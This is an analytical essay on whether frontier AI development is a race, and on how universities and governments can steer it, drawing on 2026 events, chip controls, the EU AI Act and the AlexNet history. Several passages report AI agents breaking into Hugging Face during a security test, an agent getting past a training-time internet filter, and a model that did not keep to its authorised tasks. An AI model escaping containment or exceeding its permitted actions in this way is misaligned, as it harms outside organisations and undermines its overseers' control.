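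Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one three months ahead. If a model's ability, however one measures it, doubles every six months, the leader's models are always about 1.4 times as able as the follower's. That ratio doesn't grow, and one good idea or a stolen file could close the gap.

Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three, then six weeks, and so on. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is again 1.4 times as capable as the follower. After its second it is twice as capable, and after its fourth, just over eleven months from the start, nearly five times. The lead is still three months, but the leader now makes far more progress in that time.

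So the claim about a finish line doesn't follow from AI helping with AI research, since that help could produce fast progress through steady doubling alone. For there to be a finish line, each doubling must take less time than the last for long enough, and the follower must not catch up by other means. Rendall and colleagues list several things that could prevent this. Physical resources might run short, good ideas still have to get through procurement and production, and spies might carry the leader's methods to its rivals.

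The leader would also have to turn superior AI into power over others. Some analysts fear such AI could find a rival's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence, which would make the rival's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues leave the question open, comparing anyone who speculates about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But a country that saw its rival's AI begin to improve itself rapidly might attack before the process finished, even at some risk of nuclear war.

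The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the danger is a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI safe and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the leading country's government would want such a regime and China would wait while the United States pulled ahead. They also point out that the first country to build superintelligence might fail to control it, in which case no country would win.

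Nobody has shown that a decisive lead is either impossible or likely. There is no sign of one yet in the record of 2025 and 2026, when leaders lost their places within weeks. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, goes further and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. That seems too confident, since AI may soon do much of its own research.

### What companies did in 2026

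How companies act when caution conflicts with their commercial interests is a better test of commercial pressure than what their leaders say. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models grow more capable, and it had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 does not include that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

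The race model predicts this change, because in that model a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The change is stronger evidence coming from Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI alarmed at how fast that company was moving and so had more reason than most to keep the promise. Even if Anthropic was glad to be rid of an awkward commitment and used its rivals as an excuse, it evidently thought that being overtaken would do it real harm. The change is good evidence that companies are competing, though it can't show that the competition will have a final winner.

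Six months later both companies paused some of their work anyway. In July, during a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI then suspended the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

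OpenAI began a broader pause in September, after an agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company was stopping all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

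Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, so OpenAI gave up time while its competitors moved ahead. A company that thought the finish line was close would have been very reluctant to do this.

OpenAI's sacrifice was limited because it had begun releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September and still had a leading product to sell. Its agents had also just attacked another company, and a second attack might have hurt it more, through lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, than a few weeks' delay. The pauses show that companies can stop when they have publicly lost control of their own systems. It is much less certain that they would stop for a danger that only outside researchers had noticed.

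Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down before anything worse happened. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, he wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry and proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

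Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg suggested that AI companies didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Donald Trump said that AI needed only a smart president to keep it in check. Rendall and colleagues also quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

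The only step the companies took without waiting for one another was to accept on-site evaluators, which slows them little. An evaluator may find faults and delay a release, but a company can accept one without falling behind. None of the companies slowed down on its own. Firms behave this way when they compete hard and would like some relief from it. Outsiders also have more room for influence than the strict race view allows, because the chief executives of two leading companies said publicly that they would welcome a slower pace if others accepted it too.

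### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, the American and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks would be held by November. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean the governments are discussing how to share or stop what researchers call superintelligence.

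On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency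 Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). For now, the only source for the firmer promise about military decisions is Bessent, an American official.

The rivalry continued throughout. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved despite the warmth between the two leaders.

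They also disagreed publicly about rules. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology. Xi had said in July that AI development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has offered developing countries support and open-source models. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports both speeches. Xi's offer is also a form of competition, because a country whose models are cheaper and slightly behind has good reason to want everyone to share them.

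These agreements resemble the companies' promises. Each government accepted measures that did not slow its AI development, such as an emergency channel and talks about testing, but neither accepted a limit on how fast its companies may develop AI. So the two governments are competing for leadership, but they can still cooperate on shared dangers.

The two governments' treatment of chips fits a long rivalry better than a sprint. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently tried to race. H200s remain the most advanced chips China can buy under licence, but Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within a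 few years would presumably take every chip it could get, whereas one that planned to compete for decades might well accept worse chips now to depend less on its rival later.

### Which claims survive

Competition between companies was strong enough in 2026 to make Anthropic give up a promise, but it did not prevent OpenAI from stopping training after its agents had escaped control. The United States and China also compete for leadership, though public evidence suggests they have different goals. Many in Washington want to reach AGI first, while Beijing's published plans give priority to spreading AI through the economy. The claim that there is a finish line remains unproven, but it could quickly become more plausible if one company's lead began to widen from one model to the next.

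The claim that frontier development is a race can change what people do even if it is unproven. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reported that a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's publication had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. If enough people on each side conclude that the other is racing, both may start to race, whether or not there is anything to win. Researchers who can show what the other side is building therefore have some influence over whether that happens.

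## The view that universities steer by supplying ideas, people and tests

The race models don't explain why companies all took the same technical path. One explanation, held by people who think academics matter more than their budgets suggest, is that academics found the path, published it and trained many of the people who now follow it. Klyman and colleagues argue that breakthroughs have repeatedly come from academics who were free to pursue ideas with no immediate commercial value. David Naylor, then president of the University of Toronto, said much the same in the university's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013), arguing that such research leads to uses nobody could have imagined.

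Proponents of this view have a stake in it. Klyman and colleagues want governments to invest more in public-sector AI, and one of them, Fei-Fei Li, created the dataset central to the story below. Their case is still worth considering, and its strongest version has four parts.

**Ideas are easy to copy.** Any number of companies can use the same published method at once, which they can't do with a chip. A professor who improves a method can therefore change how companies spend budgets thousands of times larger than hers. Competition strengthens this effect, because a company that ignores a better method may lose to a rival that adopts it.

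**Companies hire from university groups.** A paper rarely contains everything needed to make a method work, so companies also want the people who developed it. In 2009 students of Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at Toronto, built a model that predicted phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from sound waves. It beat anything companies had produced in three decades, according to *Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom* (Hemmadi, 2023). Microsoft and IBM took two of the students as interns. Hinton offered a third, Navdeep Jaitly, to BlackBerry's maker for a summer, but the company declined, and Jaitly went to Google, which built the technology into its Android phones.

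**Outside tests are more credible** because a company has an interest in scoring well on its own. Outsiders may also look for faults that a company would rather not measure, such as the racial and gender bias that Buolamwini and Gebru found in facial-recognition systems.

**Independent standing gives academics access to governments.** Hinton was among those who advised Canada's government on a national AI strategy in 2016, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). The following year's federal budget put $125 million into the strategy.

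The Canadian case is weaker evidence for independence than it looks. Hinton had been working part-time for Google since 2013. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* recounts that university administrators lobbied for the money alongside executives of start-ups and large corporations. Companies then contributed about $80 million to the Vector Institute, a new research centre in Toronto, which was more than either Ontario or the federal government gave, according to Hinton's *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*. Hinton adds that the money came "with almost no strings attached". Academics and companies both wanted more spending on AI research, so the episode can't show whether a professor could persuade a government to restrict what companies do.

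### How neural networks survived

The best evidence for the view is the history of neural networks, the technique behind all current frontier models. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell built early versions in the late 1950s, but they had only one layer of adjustable weights, which limited what they could learn, and nobody had a good way to train more layers. Hsu (2025) explains in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that most AI researchers had rejected the approach by the early 1970s. They preferred to write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

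Cognitive scientists in San Diego revived neural networks in the 1980s. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams rediscovered a training method called backpropagation and showed in 1986 that it worked on networks with several layers. It compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how a change in each weight would affect the error. Hinton contrasts this with changing one weight slightly, measuring whether the network improves, and keeping the change if it does. Trying each weight once in a network with a million weights would take about a million measurements, while backpropagation gets the same information from a single backward pass.

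In the 1990s neural networks fell out of favour again because other methods did better on the small datasets of the time. Hinton had moved to Toronto by then. He told the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded mostly by governments, that he came to Canada in 1987 partly because it had offered him a fellowship. Canada's national science funder, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, also supported his work.

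In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and others asked CIFAR for a programme of their own. About 15 researchers, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, made their case in a Vancouver hotel to Mel Silverman, who recommended programmes for funding. Most computer scientists thought the idea was hopeless, but Silverman, a physician, was impressed by the group's persistence and by how closely its members listened to Hinton. CIFAR gave them about $10 million over ten years.

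That is about $1 million a year for researchers at several universities, so the money can't have paid for much equipment, but it did bring them together. CIFAR encouraged them to share ideas and stick to their beliefs, according to BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men's Dreams*. The programme also started a summer school in 2005 with 28 students. More than 2,700 people have since attended it, by Sandusky's count.

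CIFAR's support probably made the neural network community larger and helped it get results sooner. But CIFAR didn't save neural networks by itself, since Hinton had other public money and a group in Switzerland was also making progress. CIFAR was also unusually patient. The result that made Hinton's approach famous came 25 years after his fellowship, which is longer than most companies would wait.

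### ImageNet and AlexNet

That result depended on a dataset from another university. In 2006 Fei-Fei Li set out to collect pictures for every noun in English, against the conventional wisdom of her field. She and her students gathered images from the internet and sorted them with WordNet, a database of words and how they relate. The task was too big for one research group, so they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label the pictures. They finished the dataset, ImageNet, in 2009, and it was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier image dataset.

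In 2010 she started an annual competition in which research teams tested their programs on ImageNet. For two years the best systems improved only slightly.

Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students, believed that neural networks would get better as they got more data. In 2011 he persuaded another student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky was unusually good at making programs run fast on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw video-game images by doing many calculations at once. Training a neural network needs the same kind of arithmetic. Krizhevsky had already written software to train a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, and he extended it to run on more than one GPU.

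Alex Krizhevsky trained the neural network later known as AlexNet on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, adjusting and retraining it for about a year. In their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that a training run took five to six days on two consumer gaming graphics cards, Nvidia GTX 580s.

The competition gave each program five guesses at what a photograph showed, out of 1,000 categories. The Toronto entry, which averaged the answers of several networks, missed 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

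Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence that October. Some veterans of image recognition weren't convinced, but Yann LeCun, who had once worked under Hinton, called it a turning point. Hsu reports that almost none of the field's leading papers had used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

### The sale to Google

In 2012 Hinton and his two students formed DNNresearch, a company with no products and no other employees. That December Hinton auctioned it from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, as *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) recounts. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind, then a small London start-up, all bid. Google bought it for $44 million, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025). That was more than four times what CIFAR had promised the whole neural-network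 programme for a decade.

The university announced the sale in March 2013. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton split his time between the company and the university. Google had recently given his research group $600,000. The deal also supported his remaining graduate students and protected their freedom to choose their research.

Besides money, Google offered Hinton a scale of computing that no university could have matched. Peter Norvig of Google said the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's, according to MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact*.

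Google employed AlexNet's authors and also acquired the rights to the program's code. Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, asked in 2020 to publish the code, and the museum worked with Google for five years to arrange the release. By then the release hardly mattered to researchers, who had long been able to use the idea by rebuilding the program from the published paper.

### What the example proves

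AlexNet shows that academics once changed the direction of AI, using about as much computing power as a keen gamer had at home. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple followed, and by Hinton's account all staked their futures on neural networks within a few years.

What would have happened without the Toronto group is harder to judge. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won four image-recognition contests with DanNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs. Someone else would probably have won on ImageNet with a similar network soon, so the Toronto group may have brought progress forward by only a year or two. Academic research as a whole had much more influence, because the most likely substitute for one academic group was another.

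DanNet used the same kind of network as Krizhevsky's program, on the same kind of chip, but it didn't change the field. Hsu attributes this to the smaller datasets in the contests it won. If Hsu is right, Li's dataset had as much to do with the change of direction as Krizhevsky's program. Li had no stake in neural networks winning, and the sceptics were already competing on her test.

Companies contributed too, though they weren't trying to redirect AI research. They supplied products, and the academics recognized what those products made possible. Nvidia made the chips, and in 2007 it released the programming system that let Krizhevsky use them for something other than graphics. Amazon ran the marketplace where Li found her workers.

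### What a repeat would need

To redirect the field in the same way again, academics would need an inexpensive experiment that shows conclusively whether a method works. In 2012, the network Krizhevsky trained in his bedroom was itself the best image-recognition system in the competition, so nobody had to guess whether the method would work at a larger scale. Today, an academic with access to computing power typically has between one and eight GPUs, according to Klyman and colleagues. That is enough to show that a method improves a small model, but a company must still spend heavily to learn whether a large model benefits too.

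Even a cheap experiment may happen outside a university. Klyman and colleagues estimate that Google's first transformer, in 2017, cost less than $1,000, which many professors could have afforded. By 2023, the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost almost $200 million.

Testing a finished model is much cheaper than training one. A professor can test a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars for the price of the queries, or study one whose weights are public. A cheap experiment with a decisive result is therefore more likely today to reveal a fault in an existing model than to establish a new way of building one.

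Companies would also have to find the result impossible to ignore. BlackBerry's maker ignored the Toronto speech model, but Google used it. Competition spreads a discovery this way only if the discovery helps whoever adopts it. If a professor shows that a popular model is dangerous, a company that ignores her may lose nothing to its rivals unless customers or a government take her side. So AlexNet's success is a poor guide to how companies would treat research that implies they should slow down.

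Finally, some of the authors would have to stay outside the companies to train the next group of students and test what companies do with the method. Otherwise, academics' influence would end with the discovery. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) treats Hinton's move as an early sign of a much wider shift of researchers into companies, where they publish far less. It also calls universities active participants whose policies affect who stays. Toronto took an active part in 2013, when its partnerships office helped to complete the sale.

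### Whether supplying a method gives a say in its use

The main objection to this view is that inventing a method doesn't give the inventor control over how others use it. Hinton is an awkward example for the view's supporters. He had as good a claim as anyone to have set the direction of modern AI, and he worked for a decade at Google, one of the leading AI companies. He left in 2023 over the risks of rapid, unrestrained AI development, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton*. The following year he was still complaining that far more people were working on making AI better than on keeping it under control.

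Defenders of the view can reply that companies choose from the methods they know about, so whoever introduces a new one influences the choice. Until 2012, a company that wanted to recognise photographs had little reason to consider a deep neural network, which then became the obvious choice. Google would have built something different, or built it later, if researchers had abandoned neural networks in the 1990s, even though Hinton didn't decide what Google would build.

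People who move from universities to companies can extend this influence. Sutskever went on to co-found OpenAI and become its chief scientist. As a student, he believed that neural networks would improve with more data, an idea that resembles the strategy frontier companies later followed on a far larger scale.

The reply is right about direction, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Academics can offer companies new methods but can't withdraw them after publication, and companies choose among them for their own reasons. They adopted neural networks because they worked better, which happened to be what Hinton wanted too. Academics who want companies to build safer systems can influence them in the same way if they find a safer method that is at least as good commercially. If the safer method costs more, they will probably need customers or governments to make companies use it.

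## The view that governments hold the strongest levers

The main argument for governments is that a law can make every company adopt a safer method at once, so that none falls behind by adopting it alone. In Gan's model, a limit on every company's computing slows the race far more than one company's restraint does, and only a government could impose such a limit on companies that didn't want it. Unlike academic researchers, governments can also forbid a product, fine its maker, refuse to buy from it or cut off its supply of chips.

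On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for stricter government rules, as Grande reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026). Both companies had paused some of their own work that year, and a binding rule could have made their rivals pause too.

### Withholding chips

The US government can limit how much training Chinese companies do, without inspecting any models, by limiting how many Nvidia chips reach China.

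The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and officials later reviewed licence applications with a presumption of refusal. Trump's policy has been less steady. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that his administration halted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the American limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

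A rule published in January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could sell China at most one H200 for every two it sold to American customers. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, which incurred a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Nvidia still couldn't sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

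In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler also pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

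By then much of the resistance was coming from Beijing. The first H200 chips reached mainland China in August, but each buyer had to keep most of its allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters figures cited by Financial Express.

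That last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the usual price. Sales in other quarters could explain some of the difference, but Kessler had called the total very small in July.

Chinese companies had also been using Blackwell chips in data centres abroad. An interim rule of 16 November requires large data centres that want Nvidia chips to certify that they don't serve Chinese customers, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even the chips it had licences to sell. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops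 selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI companies, but nobody has shown by how much. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He was in a position to know, though he had an interest in getting the rule withdrawn. However, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of leading Chinese models whose published weights contain numerical patterns suggesting that the developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If the study is right, the ban didn't keep the chips from the developers, though it may have made them scarcer and more expensive.

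Chip controls have had a clearer effect on the direction of China's chip industry. Like Bessent, Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks China has turned away H200s to build up its own chipmakers. Controls therefore tend to weaken with use, since each new restriction gives the buyer more reason to find other suppliers.

The controls don't slow American companies, which can buy the chips that China can't. They may lengthen America's lead, and in the race model a longer lead lets the leader take more care. But an American frontier company's closest rivals are mostly other American companies, and the controls don't affect its lead over them.

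### Europe's powers over models

The European Union's AI Act applies to the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion, and losing its European customers could cost it far more.

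So far the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

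Formal proceedings would test how far the Act reaches. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts agree, the EU will gain some control over how companies run their experiments. Otherwise, companies could do their riskiest work before the law applies.

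The Act now legally requires developers to reduce serious risks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed a code of practice that commits them to report safety incidents. There is no public evidence that the Act has slowed the development of a frontier model.

Since 2 December, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban changes the direction of AI, but only narrowly. Almost everyone agrees that such material is harmful, whereas there is no similar agreement that making AI more capable is harmful.

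### American states and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so American officials have relied on state statutes and general consumer protection law. Of the state laws, Illinois's SB 315 most directly requires outside scrutiny, through annual independent audits starting in 2028. A company that sells the same model everywhere can't easily confine such an audit to Illinois, so one state's law could change how the company accounts for its safety work nationwide. But the law has had little time to change anything, and companies may release several generations of models before the first audit. Its effect on the pace of AI development will depend on what happens to a company that fails an audit.

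California sued OpenAI under existing laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of endangering the public by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, and called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

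Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation and a court order that would make OpenAI monitor its systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The penalties may be small, since it would take 400,000 violations to reach $1 billion. The order could matter much more, because it would let a judge decide how a frontier company runs its experiments. For now, the suit has not changed the pace or conditions of OpenAI's work, and OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards before Bonta filed it.

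The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it sent both companies civil subpoenas, which Curi first reported in *Scoop* (2026) and the agency confirmed to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requires the company to provide records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath.

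These subpoenas compel the companies to hand over evidence, not to build anything differently, though a later case might. But a law against deception is easier to use against a company that promises safety and fails to provide it than against one that promises nothing, so it could lead companies to make fewer promises.

### Buying and refusing to buy

Governments are also customers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then fell out over military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

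In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label American officials had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged its use of both. One covers the risk that an adversary will compromise a military system. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under that statute, finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. The other covers the same kind of risk from "any person", and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under it by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't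 reach the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The government may now be able to use this statute against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). The ruling may not last, because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

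The dispute is awkward for anyone who hopes that governments will make AI safer, because the Pentagon was punishing a company for its safety restrictions. The government also used its power and didn't get its way. Anthropic says that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). That is about 400 times the value of the contract. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development.

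The Pentagon has changed the conditions under which its contractors can use AI, but it hasn't visibly changed the pace or direction of Anthropic's work. A smaller company that needed military contracts might have dropped its restrictions.

### The White House Accord

The White House has asked the companies for much less than the law could demand. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary Accord of 29 September covers audits, internal controls and board oversight. On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it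 "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires them. Voluntary agreements can move faster than statutes partly because nobody has to agree on penalties for breaking them. The Accord could still have some legal force through the FTC, since a company that falsely claimed to comply might be deceiving its customers. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more interested in American leadership than in regulation.

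The Accord may change the conditions of AI development, but Trump has refused to slow the pace of development. On the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding. Even a binding version would let companies develop AI as fast as they liked, provided they had the required controls and audits.

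### Whether governments can afford to use their power

The main objection to this view is that governments depend on the companies they would have to restrain, partly for expertise. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. The Commission has had to ask Anthropic and OpenAI for details of the companies' own failures.

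Governments also need investment and military systems. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

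Yet California sued OpenAI, and by November Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". A government that can buy from several competing companies doesn't need any one of them for long, so competition strengthens its position even as it makes the companies less cautious. The shortage of expertise is a more serious problem, because a regulator that can't judge a model has to rely on the developer or outside evaluators.

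Defenders of the view reply that a power can change behaviour before anyone uses it. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company €300 million in delays, and skipping it could bring a fine of €1.5 billion. A company that cared only about money would take the measure if it thought the chance of a fine was greater than one in five. A regulator with few expert staff may struggle to make the chance look that high, which weakens even the powers it hasn't used.

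Companies' actions in 2026 provide some evidence for the reply. Nvidia stopped sales that the government had licensed, and on the same day announced a board committee on national security and export controls. But China was already refusing the chips, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had campaigned for the sales, had resigned the week before. The six companies signed the Accord while the White House was considering binding rules, though Anthropic and OpenAI had been asking for rules anyway.

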